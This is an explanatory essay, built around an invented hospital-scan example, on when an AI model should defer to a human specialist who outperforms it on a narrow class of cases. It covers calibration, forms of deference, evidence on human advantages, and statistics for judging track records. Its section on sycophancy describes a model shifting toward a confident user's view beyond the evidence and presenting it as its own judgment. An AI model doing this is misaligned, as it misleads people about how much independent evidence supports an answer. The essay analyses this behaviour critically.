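# When a capable AI should defer to a person who outperforms it in one domain

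## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI model can be more accurate than a person on most tasks they both do and still be less accurate on one narrow class of cases. The person may have spent twenty years reading scans for a single rare disease or maintaining one old piece of software. When they disagree about such a case, the model's better overall record is a poor guide to which of them is right. The model needs another basis for deciding whether to keep its own answer, move towards the person's, or leave the decision to the person.

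Philosophers of knowledge have long asked when one should believe somebody who is better placed to know. Machine-learning researchers work on "learning to defer", training a system to predict which cases a human expert should decide. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have mostly worried instead that their models give way too easily to whoever is using them. These fields use the same words, especially "defer", for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

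### Why a higher average does not settle it

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI model to judge from each scan whether a patient has a certain disease. The model is right on 95% of all scans. A tenth of the scans are of a rare kind, and the model is right on 88% of those, while a specialist at the hospital is right on 94%.

Out of every 1,000 scans, 900 are common, and the model gets 862 of them right. The other 100 are rare, and it gets 88 of them right, for a total of 950. If the hospital gives the rare scans to the specialist instead, it can expect 94 right answers on them and 956 in all. Overall accuracy rises only from 95.0% to 95.6%, but the change removes about an eighth of all mistakes and half of the mistakes on rare scans.

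The gain equals the share of cases handed over times the difference in accuracy on those cases, which here is 0.10 × (0.94 − 0.88) = 0.006. The specialist's accuracy on other cases does not affect the gain. If the specialist got only 80% of the common scans right, their overall accuracy would be 81.4%, nearly fourteen points below the model's, but handing over the rare scans would still add six correct answers per thousand scans overall. The specialist has a narrow advantage, meaning higher accuracy on a defined class of cases despite lower accuracy overall.

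The formula assumes that somebody can pick out the rare scans before anyone knows the answer. If the hospital mistakenly sent the specialist 50 common scans along with the 100 rare ones, it would lose about eight right answers on the common scans and gain only six on the rare ones. A narrow advantage is useful only if the model can tell which cases belong to the class.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks when people should defer to AI systems, the reverse of the present question. It starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, someone whose word should carry special weight in what one believes. On that definition, someone is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time, if they are in a substantially better position than that person in that domain. Lange separates this from expertise, which requires meeting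 an absolute standard and being better than most people in the community. A fully qualified radiologist is an expert, but is not an authority for a model that reads the same scans more accurately, and a technician with no title could be one. Lange also lists "domain mismatch" among the grounds for withholding deference, meaning that the claim lies outside the area in which anyone has validated the authority. A specialist's advantage on rare scans therefore gives the model no reason to defer to the specialist on common ones, or on how to treat the patient.

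### Fifty cases that both have read

In practice, a hospital can have a track record, but nobody gives the model the figures 94% and 88%. A track record is a person's past judgments on a class of cases, scored against what turned out to be true. In this example, the record consists of 50 rare scans that the specialist and the model each read without seeing the other's answer.

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong | Total |
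|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 3 | 50 |

The totals match the rates above exactly, which would seldom happen in a real record. With fifty cases, those rates are also less certain than the percentages make them look.

The four inner cells are more informative than the totals. The specialist and the model gave the same answer on 43 scans (42 right and 1 wrong), so on those it made no difference whose judgment the hospital followed. On the other seven, the specialist was right five times and the model twice, which accounts for the specialist's whole lead of three. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 49 scans, two more than the specialist alone. So the model's reading still has some value when the two disagree, even though the specialist is right more often in those cases.

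The value of having both parties judge a case depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. If errors are independent and the error rates are 6% and 12%, both parties would be wrong on 0.06 × 0.12 = 0.72% of scans, or about 0.36 scans in fifty. The record has one scan that both got wrong, which is too few to tell whether their errors tend to occur together.

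Suppose instead that the specialist's three mistakes were all on scans that the model also got wrong. The specialist would still have 47 right and the model 44, but they would disagree on only three scans, and the specialist would be right on all three. The model's opinion would then add nothing to the specialist's. This might well happen if both had learned from the same mislabelled images. The two accuracy figures cannot distinguish this situation from the one in the table, so a good record keeps the answers case by case.

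### Confidence, and a scale for it

Both parties usually have some degree of confidence in their answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers that a well-calibrated reader gives with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, counts calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has.

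A model can be well calibrated on average and still overestimate its ability on the very cases where the specialist does better. Suppose the model gave 95% confidence to every scan it read. It would be perfectly calibrated over the whole thousand, but overconfident by seven points on the rare kind, where it is right only 88% of the time. Its confidence scores would not distinguish those scans from the rest.

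Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing confidence. The alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. The specialist's 94% is odds of about 15.7 to 1, or log-odds of 2.75. The model's 88% is log-odds of 1.99.

Log-odds stretch out the region near certainty, which is why *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses them. The paper points out that a move from 50% to 55% is close to trivial, while the numerically smaller move from 95% to 99% is large. In log-odds, the first is a step of 0.2 and the second a step of 1.65. The larger step fits the stakes, because going from 95% to 99% reduces mistakes from one in twenty to one in a hundred.

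Log-odds are also preferable because they make it convenient to combine the model's judgment with a specialist's. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. For example, a sign that is four times as likely in a scan with the disease as in a scan without it adds 1.39 to the log-odds of disease, whatever they were before.

### Four responses to an expert

Suppose a new rare scan comes in. The model's own reading puts the probability of disease at 80%. The specialist looks at the scan and calls it clear.

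The model might defer in the strict sense, which means replacing its own judgment with the specialist's because of who holds it. If it takes the specialist's record at face value, its probability of disease is then 6%, the specialist's error rate. Or the model might give the specialist's judgment some weight and combine it with its own, ending up somewhere between 80% and 6%, perhaps at 20%.

Lange describes the same two options for a person facing an AI system. On the first view, AI Preemptionism, the authority's verdict replaces the person's own reasons. On the "total evidence" view, which Lange favours, the verdict is a contributory reason that the person weighs with their other reasons. Both definitions apply equally when an AI faces a human authority.

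Handover is different because it concerns the decision and need not change the estimate. The model lets the specialist decide the case, but it may still put the probability of disease at 80% and record that in the file. A system can be very good at choosing when to hand over a case without ever revising its estimates. Machine-learning researchers use "deferring" in this sense. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes learning to defer as a setting in which a model chooses whether to act itself or hand the example to a human or another expert.

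Handover discards the machine's own information, which weighting would use. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial task. Each case has two yes-or-no features and belongs to one of four classes. The machine sees only the first feature and the human expert only the second. In the simplest version, the two features together determine the class and all four classes are equally common. Either party alone can narrow the answer to two classes but must then guess between them, and is right half the time. Handing the case to the other party doesn't improve those odds. If the machine instead asks for the expert's view and combines it with its own, it is right every time. The scans are less extreme, but a plain handover would still lose the two cases in fifty that only the model got right.

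The remaining response is to obey an instruction, which people often confuse with adopting a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, supplies reasons to believe something. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that to obey is to do what a person says because that person says it, and most theorists agree that the duty comes from the directive's source, not its content. Who is speaking also matters for deference, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse. But a directive is binding because the speaker has the standing to give it, and a person can have that standing without any narrow advantage. If the head of the department tells the model to file the scan as clear, the model may have good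 reason to comply and still put the probability of disease at 80%.

Developers already ask models to comply with some instructions without accepting that the person giving them is right. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and attempt the fix as asked. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause, they want it to comply and to express any disagreement it has. They also say that Claude should not blindly trust or defer to Anthropic on all things.

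OpenAI takes a similar position on decisions. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 version of its public description of how its models should behave. In the post, OpenAI wants models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that sets the limit. A model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

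### Agreeing with whoever sounds sure

Suppose a hospital visitor the model has no information about looks at the same scan and says with complete confidence that it is clear, using the same words as the specialist. If the model then reports that the scan is probably clear, it has made none of the four responses.

The visitor's tone determined how far the model moved toward the visitor's judgment. The model did not adopt the judgment because of who the visitor was, since it had no information about that. Nor did it weight the judgment, which would have meant basing the size of the move on how often the visitor is right. The visitor gave no instruction, and the model did not hand over the decision. It issued the answer as its own, so anyone who reads the file will count two opinions where there is only one.

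Confidence can be evidence that someone is right, because some people are sure mainly when they are right. But only a scored record of a person's confident and hesitant answers could show whether they are calibrated in this way. A job title can't show this. Askell and colleagues allow businesses that deploy Claude to tell it to trust what users say about their occupation, which may establish that a user is a radiologist, but not how often this radiologist is right about rare scans.

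A model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. The paper's ideal is Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new information. By this definition, factual sycophancy is a matter of degree. If the user is right only half the time, their opinion should not change the model's log-odds at all, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% confidence on hearing it has moved 0.98 too far in log-odds.

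Botas and colleagues define sycophancy in much the same way: a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance, beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. They call this "epistemic deference", an unfortunate term because the behavior lacks what makes deference reasonable. They note that a patient who changes a belief after hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, because the diagnosis is new evidence. But someone who is nearly certain that a deal will fail, and tells a hopeful boss that there is still a chance, has partly given way without endorsing the boss's view. They treat instructions separately from conversation, because going along with a premise is often part of carrying out an instruction. In those cases, they count it against a model only when the model clearly should have questioned the premise.

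*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages what it calls epistemic integrity, which includes grounding in fact and proper calibration. One such cue is the user presenting themselves as an expert. Under this definition, genuine agreement is not sycophancy, nor is changing a view in response to new evidence.

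Their definition does not require the answer to be false, which seems right. If the visitor happens to be correct about the scan, the model has still agreed for a bad reason. A model can also defer to the specialist for a good reason and be wrong. Had it adopted the specialist's answer on all fifty scans, it would have been wrong on three, including two that it had read correctly itself. Deference would have caused those two mistakes, but they would not be sycophancy, because the record gave the model good grounds to defer.

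## Where people still outperform strong models

The specialist who beats the model on rare scans is hypothetical. Real examples are hard to find in late 2026, because most published comparisons test typical professionals, and seldom the best person for one kind of case, against models that developers have since replaced. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed such comparisons and found that AI systems had passed expert scores on many tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, while people kept an advantage in long projects, unfamiliar problems and physical work. Much of the evidence for these human advantages comes from tests from 2023 to 2025, so some of them may already be gone.

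If a person is worse than the model at most things but better at one, something must explain the advantage. They may know a fact that the model doesn't, or know the patient, client or workplace. They may have practised on one kind of case for years, or be able to see and touch something the model can't. The source of the advantage determines which cases it applies to and how long it lasts.

### A fact the model doesn't have

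The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when a person should overrule a formula in the 1950s. Suppose a formula uses a professor's habits to predict a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then a friend hears that the professor has just broken a leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to be included in it and this one makes the trip very unlikely. Meehl's own review of the evidence still favoured formulas over human prediction, and he expected clinicians to make exceptions of this kind too often.

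The friend's advantage comes from having heard the news, not from any special skill at predicting professors. Anyone else who had heard it would have done as well, and adding the news to the formula's inputs would end the advantage.

The specialist's lead on the rare scans is only three scans in fifty, so it could come from information the model didn't have. Perhaps three patients had old surgical scars that look like the disease, and the specialist had read their surgical notes while the model had only the images. The model would then have good reason to defer only on patients whose notes it can't see.

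*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough test in medicine. In 2025, patients at a Boston primary care clinic described their complaint in a text chat with AMIE, a Google chatbot that runs on Gemini 2.5 models, and saw a doctor within five days. The doctor could examine the patient and open the medical records, while AMIE had only the chat.

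For 98 patients, panels of three physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from the doctors and from AMIE without knowing whose they were. The panels rated the doctors' plans as significantly more practical and more cost-effective, but found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The clinic had sent the doctors AMIE's transcript beforehand, and in most of the surveys they returned, the doctors reported having had a chance to read it, so the study did not quite compare doctors alone with AI alone.

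In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave another version of AMIE and 21 primary care doctors the same information. Both handled 100 scenarios by text chat with the same clinical guidelines, and an actor played the patient over three visits in each scenario. Specialists judged AMIE's recommended treatments appropriate in 87% of scenarios at the first visit and 94% at the third, compared with 66% and 71% for the doctors. The doctors did not significantly outperform AMIE on any measure.

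Google developed AMIE and ran this study, and the scenarios followed published guidelines, which suits a system designed to look them up. The two studies also used different raters and different versions of AMIE. Still, the results fit Meehl's example. The doctors' advantage appeared in the real clinic, where they had more information, and it was in judging what would work there.

### Knowing the patient, the client or the place

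Some knowledge about a patient is harder to give a model than a fact such as a broken leg. In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, a 2026 article for The Conversation, Andrew Parsons accepts that AI is approaching and sometimes exceeding doctors at diagnosis, but argues that doctors are better at deciding what to do next. Parsons imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy but chooses treatment because he can't bear to live with an untreated tumour. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat than the cancer, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Medical records will show the heart failure but probably not the first man's dread of waiting.

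The argument is plausible, but Parsons names no experiment in which doctors chose treatments better than AI did, and experiments on written cases suggest the opposite. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview five case descriptions with questions about the next steps in care. Its median score was 86%, far above the earlier scores of 34% for doctors who could search the internet and medical references and 42% for the older GPT-4, though five cases is a small sample. The earlier scores apparently come from the Stanford experiment that Armitage (2025) reported in *Study suggests physician’s medical decisions benefit from chatbot*.

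*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that tests based on written cases put doctors at a disadvantage, on the AI's "home turf", because another clinician has already seen the patient and decided what to write down.

*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* gives this objection some support. A hospital's heart team had scheduled 80 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve for either surgery or a valve replacement through a catheter. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, chose between the same two treatments for each patient. The researchers measured agreement with the team by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When the models read the original medical reports, none scored above 0.22. When they read case summaries prepared by people, with guideline knowledge added, the best reached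 0.63. All nine models are now old, and the study treated the team's choices as correct, though the team may sometimes have been wrong.

Where doctors still choose treatments better than models do, their advantage seems to come more from working out what matters about a particular patient than from reasoning from a finished description. None of these studies tested Parsons's strongest case, a doctor who has known the patient for years. Even in the Boston clinic, patients did not always see their regular doctor.

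### Practice with quick feedback

A person can also interpret the same information better than the model does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust when the subject contains regularities to learn and the person has practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A specialist who gets a biopsy result within days of each rare scan meets both conditions. A colleague who seldom hears how cases turned out may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

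People also have an advantage in rare cases. Margondai and colleagues point out that people learn from far fewer examples than language models need, and that models in use do not keep learning as people do. A specialist can improve with each biopsy, but a model does not change until its developer retrains it.

Forecasting tournaments are a good way to test practised human judgment against AI, because every question gets a definite answer and the organisers score everyone by the same rule. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the best bots, which combine language models with news searches. In spring 2026, ten Pros and the top ten bots forecast the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest standings, in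 which a negative score means that the Pros were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

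A near-tie on average could still hide narrow advantages. In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but finished only just ahead overall because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros led by 5.02 points on multiple-choice questions, while the bots led by 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. These differences are based on only nine multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus advises against giving them much credence.

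A second comparison reached a similar result by a weaker method. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in the question, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats. The problem doesn't affect the Metaculus results, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

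De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, de Neufville thought the models were nearly as good (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

### Seeing and touching

Some information is available only to someone in the room. A doctor can press on a patient's abdomen or take a second image from another angle, while the model has to wait for someone to report the result. People also still far outperform robots at physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues. Because that figure measures physical performance, it is relevant to deference only where a person must handle something to judge it.

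Judging from images is different, because the model gets the same picture as the person. People vary enormously in how well they recognize faces, and a few "super recognizers" are exceptionally good. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test and researchers compared human judgments of facial similarity with those of six recognition systems. The systems generally agreed most with the people who scored highest. David Dobolyi, the lead author, concluded that the systems perform about as well as higher-scoring people and that an average reviewer may be no better than a given system.

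The study measured agreement, which is weaker evidence than accuracy because a person and a system can agree and both be wrong. It doesn't show whether the best recognizers beat the best systems. But if super recognizers and systems tend to judge faces the same way, they may also make the same mistakes, which would make super recognizers less useful for checking a system's matches.

### How quickly a lead can disappear

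The clearest academic example is GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. According to Margondai and colleagues, experts with PhD-level training scored 65% when researchers built the test in late 2023, and the best model scored 39%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%. They write that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly taken one to two years to do so from well below the expert score.

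Medical diagnosis changed about as fast. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites an analysis of 83 studies, mostly of models from the generation of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which expert physicians were 15.8% more accurate than the models. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o1 on 79 emergency-room cases from a Boston hospital. With the information available when patients first arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. By the time of admission, when the records held more information, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk from eleven points to four, or three of the 79 cases.

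In mathematics, people's lead over AI systems on one test shrank within four months. In the First Proof project, academic mathematicians give AI systems sets of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Each problem comes from a mathematician who has already solved it, so whenever a system fails, at least one person has outperformed it. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported in June that the best of four systems had solved six problems and that none of the four had solved three of the others. Lauren Williams, a mathematician in the project, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the existing literature. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that the best system had solved nine of ten new problems and that at least one system had solved each of the ten, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

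Accountants lost their lead in much the same way. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test by Mercor, which sells such evaluations. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, did four month-end closing tasks that required searching a company's files for the right figures. They averaged about 37%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 attempts.

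The result is weaker evidence against accountants than it seems. Mercor had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and a single overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, so they lacked the knowledge of a particular client that might have given them an advantage. The test therefore can't show whether a company's own accountant would have done better.

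### How long a record stays valid

A specialist who reads 47 scans correctly to the model's 44 has outperformed only one version of one model. If the hospital installs a successor that makes half as many mistakes on rare scans, the successor will also get about 47 right, and the specialist's advantage will be gone. The earlier results are still good evidence of how well the specialist reads scans, but the model they tested is no longer the one the hospital uses.

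If the hospital has kept the fifty scans and their outcomes, it can replace the model's half of the record in an afternoon by having the new model read all the scans. The specialist doesn't need to read them again. The hospital has to make sure that the new model was not trained on those scans. First Proof requires unpublished problems because of the same risk.

The specialist's advantage can also end without a new version of the model. If the specialist does better because of surgical notes that the model can't see, a better model may not narrow the gap, but giving the existing model the notes could close it immediately. The hospital should therefore repeat the test whenever the model's inputs change, and record with each result the model version and the information each reader had.

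## Judging from a track record whether a person is better

On the fifty rare scans, the specialist leads the model 47 to 44. From this record, the hospital needs to estimate how likely the specialist is to read the next rare scan correctly, and how likely the specialist is to really be the better reader. The first estimate uses all fifty scans, and the second uses only seven.

### Why the specialist is probably below 94%

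A reader who scores 47 out of 50 may have a true accuracy of 97% and have been slightly unlucky, or a true accuracy of 90% and have been slightly lucky. The score fits both about equally well, so if 90% readers are more common, the second explanation is more likely. A good estimate of the person's accuracy therefore lies between their own score and the average for similar people. Moving the estimate toward that average is called shrinkage.

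The hospital needs a starting estimate, or prior, that doesn't depend on the specialist's record. Suppose that radiologists in general average 85% on rare scans, and about two-thirds of them fall between 77% and 93%. A Beta(17,3) distribution describes this well. Using it has the same effect as adding 20 imaginary scans to the record, 17 of them read correctly:

(17 + 47) / (20 + 50) = 64/70 = 91.4%

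The real scans make up 50 of the 70, so the estimate moves 71% of the way from the average of 85% to the specialist's own 94%. On these assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the specialist's true accuracy is between 84% and 97%.

The same prior lowers the model's 88% to 87.1% and the specialist's lead from 6 points to 4.3. If the hospital instead started the model's estimate at 95%, the model's accuracy on all scans, the estimate would end at 90% and the lead would be only 1.4 points. But 95% would be the wrong starting point if rare scans are harder for everybody, as the radiologists' average suggests.

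The less people differ in skill, the more an estimate should shrink toward the average. If nearly all radiologists were close to 85%, the prior might be worth 100 imaginary scans, and the specialist's estimate would fall to 88%. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, describes an extreme case, a study of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals in which the median reliability of individual results was 0.1. Reliability is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between people, so a typical physician's estimate should move only a tenth of the way from the average to their own result.

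A hospital with five radiologists can't measure how much radiologists differ, so it has to take its prior from elsewhere or guess one. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, warn that such estimates can be sensitive to the prior when comparable cases are few. The hospital should at least try several priors and check whether the specialist stays ahead under each.

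### Only seven scans bear on who is better

The two readers disagreed on seven scans, which split five to two in the specialist's favour. The scans on which they agreed don't favour either reader. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 58 times in 128 (p = 0.45).

With seven disagreements, only a clean sweep would pass the usual 0.05 threshold. Even six to one gives a p-value of 0.125.

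To find out how many scans the hospital would need, suppose that the rates in the record are the true ones. Only the specialist is right on 10% of scans and only the model on 4%, so they disagree in this way on 14% and differ in accuracy by 6 points. For an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the number of scans that both must read is about

n = [1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √(0.14 − 0.06²)]² / 0.06² ≈ 300

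The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. About 42 of the 300 scans would be informative disagreements. Since one scan in ten is of the rare kind, the hospital would have to scan about 3,000 patients to collect all 300. If the true lead were three points, it would need about 1,200 rare scans.

Few people have records that long. According to the same review of surgeons, many studies found that judging an individual surgeon with more than 80% statistical power required far more operations than were available. England's National Health Service began publishing individual surgeons' mortality rates in June 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* cites a warning from that time that the figures could cause "false complacency". When a surgeon has done few operations, an unremarkable death rate is weak evidence that the surgeon is safe.

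### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

A p-value of 0.45 doesn't show that the specialist and the model are equally good. The economist Charles Manski thinks medical researchers often mistake a statistically insignificant difference for no difference. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he cites an early trial of a drug pair for severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients given the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 patients not given them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit. Manski argues that a doctor could reasonably have taken the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs. The much larger British RECOVERY trial later found that they did not reduce deaths, but doctors in early 2020 had to decide without that result.

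Requiring a statistically significant difference puts the burden of proof on whichever option would replace the current one. Manski accepts that this might be reasonable if the standard treatment is known to work well. A hospital that keeps using the model until the specialist's lead becomes significant puts that burden on the specialist, even though the model has the worse record on these scans.

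Manski prefers to judge a rule by its regret, which is the probability of making the wrong choice multiplied by how much worse that choice is than the right one. In common settings, choosing whichever option did better on average, which Manski calls the empirical success rule, comes close to minimising the worst possible regret. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) found that this rule performs much better than hypothesis testing by this kind of standard.

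Suppose the specialist is in fact six points better than the model at reading rare scans. After fifty scans, a hospital that waits for a statistically significant difference has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. It will therefore keep the model 90% of the time and lose an average of 5.4 right answers per hundred rare scans. A hospital that follows whichever has the better record will choose wrongly about 13% of the time and lose about 0.8. If the model is instead six points better, following the record still loses about 0.8, while waiting loses almost nothing. Waiting for significance therefore avoids a small loss when the model is better but accepts a much larger one when the specialist is.

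Using regret to set the sample size also leads to smaller studies. One melanoma trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and a colleague calculated that 488 would have been enough to choose a nearly optimal treatment, given the losses that the trial's researchers accepted in their design.

The hospital can also estimate directly how likely the specialist is to be better. If it starts with no view on how often the specialist is right when the two disagree, a five-to-two split in the specialist's favor makes it 86% likely that the specialist is right more than half the time. If it starts out fairly confident that the two are evenly matched, the probability is about 72%. Either way, the specialist is probably better, but the specialist's time is expensive. With a lead of 4.3 points, the specialist has to read about 23 rare scans for each additional right answer, and whether that is worthwhile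 depends on how much harm a mistake does.

Another option is to collect more data before deciding. Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculate the highest price worth paying for a further study. This price rises as the evidence gets weaker, and if more data cost too much, their method reduces to the empirical success rule. The hospital can collect data more easily than the agencies they have in mind, because it can let the specialist decide the rare scans now while the specialist and the AI both keep reading them separately. Each new scan then adds to the record at little extra cost.

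### Luck among many candidates

These calculations assume the hospital picked the specialist before looking at the scores. If it instead tested 100 people, each exactly as accurate as the model, at 88%, about five would score 48 or more out of 50 by luck, and about thirteen would score at least 47. The top scorer would probably have 49 or 50. If the hospital then gave the best performers 50 new scans each, they would average 44 correct.

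A second test of this kind is the simplest protection, as long as the hospital ignores the first score when judging the result. Shrinkage also helps if the prior is about right, because it pulls even the highest scores close to the average when candidates hardly differ.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release each defendant before trial, and could override it. The researchers estimated that 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random.

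One study compared judges with an algorithm using 37,855 cases, or about 610 per judge, but its estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. The study corrected for sampling error to estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm. A court could learn from this that roughly six of its judges deserved more freedom, but it couldn't tell which ones.

### Which cases to count

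A record can also mislead if it covers the wrong cases. The specialist is much less accurate than the model over all the hospital's scans, so a record of all scans would hide the specialist's advantage on rare ones. A narrower class of scans can show the advantage, but it contains fewer cases. Suppose that four of the fifty patients had had earlier surgery, and that the specialist read all four scans correctly and the model read two correctly. With the Beta(17,3) prior, the specialist's estimated accuracy for such patients is 21/24, or 87.5%. This is lower than the estimate for rare scans in general, because with only four scans the prior has five-sixths of the weight.

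According to Manski, medical researchers facing this trade-off often report results only for groups large enough for a conventional test, which leaves doctors with little information about smaller groups. A better approach is to use the wider class as the starting point for judging the narrower one. For the four surgical patients, the specialist's results on the other 46 rare scans are a better guide than the average radiologist's results.

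The hospital should define the class before it looks at the scores, using only features it can see on a new scan before anyone knows the answer. If it searches twenty subgroups for one in which the specialist leads, it will probably find one by luck, just as it would if it searched many candidates for one who leads. Knowing why the specialist does better also helps the hospital choose a class. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, points out that examining how experts reach their answers helps show how far their accuracy carries over to new questions. If the specialist does better because they recognise surgical scars, then patients with scars are a sensible class.

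One reader can score higher than an equally good one by getting easier cases. Suppose the specialist and the model are both right on 96% of sharp images and 80% of blurred ones. If five of the specialist's fifty scans are blurred and 25 of the model's fifty are, their expected scores are about 47 and 44. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that case mix and referral patterns can substantially affect surgeons' published results even after statistical adjustment. The hospital avoids the problem by giving both readers the same fifty scans. When two people can't handle the same cases, random assignment is the next best option, and Angelova and colleagues relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in the court they studied.

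### Outcomes that nobody learns

Scoring the fifty scans also requires knowing the correct answer for each one. Suppose the hospital takes a biopsy only when the specialist suspects disease. If the specialist calls a scan clear and the model doesn't, nobody finds out which reading was right. If the hospital counts every scan without a biopsy as a correct reading, the specialist's missed cases never appear in the record as errors.

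Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether they would return for trial. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a lender. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, but there was no such data when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved.

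The missing outcomes can make it unclear even who is ahead. Suppose the specialist suspected disease on three of the seven disputed scans, and biopsies proved the specialist right on two of them and the model right on one. The other four scans have no biopsy. The specialist leads by five scans if the specialist was right on all four, but the model leads by three if the model was right on all four.

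One way around this is to compare decision-makers who act on different shares of cases, as Lakkaraju and colleagues do with a method they call contraction. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since more outcomes are known for that judge's cases. The algorithm then detains the riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare how many of the defendants released by each had bad outcomes.

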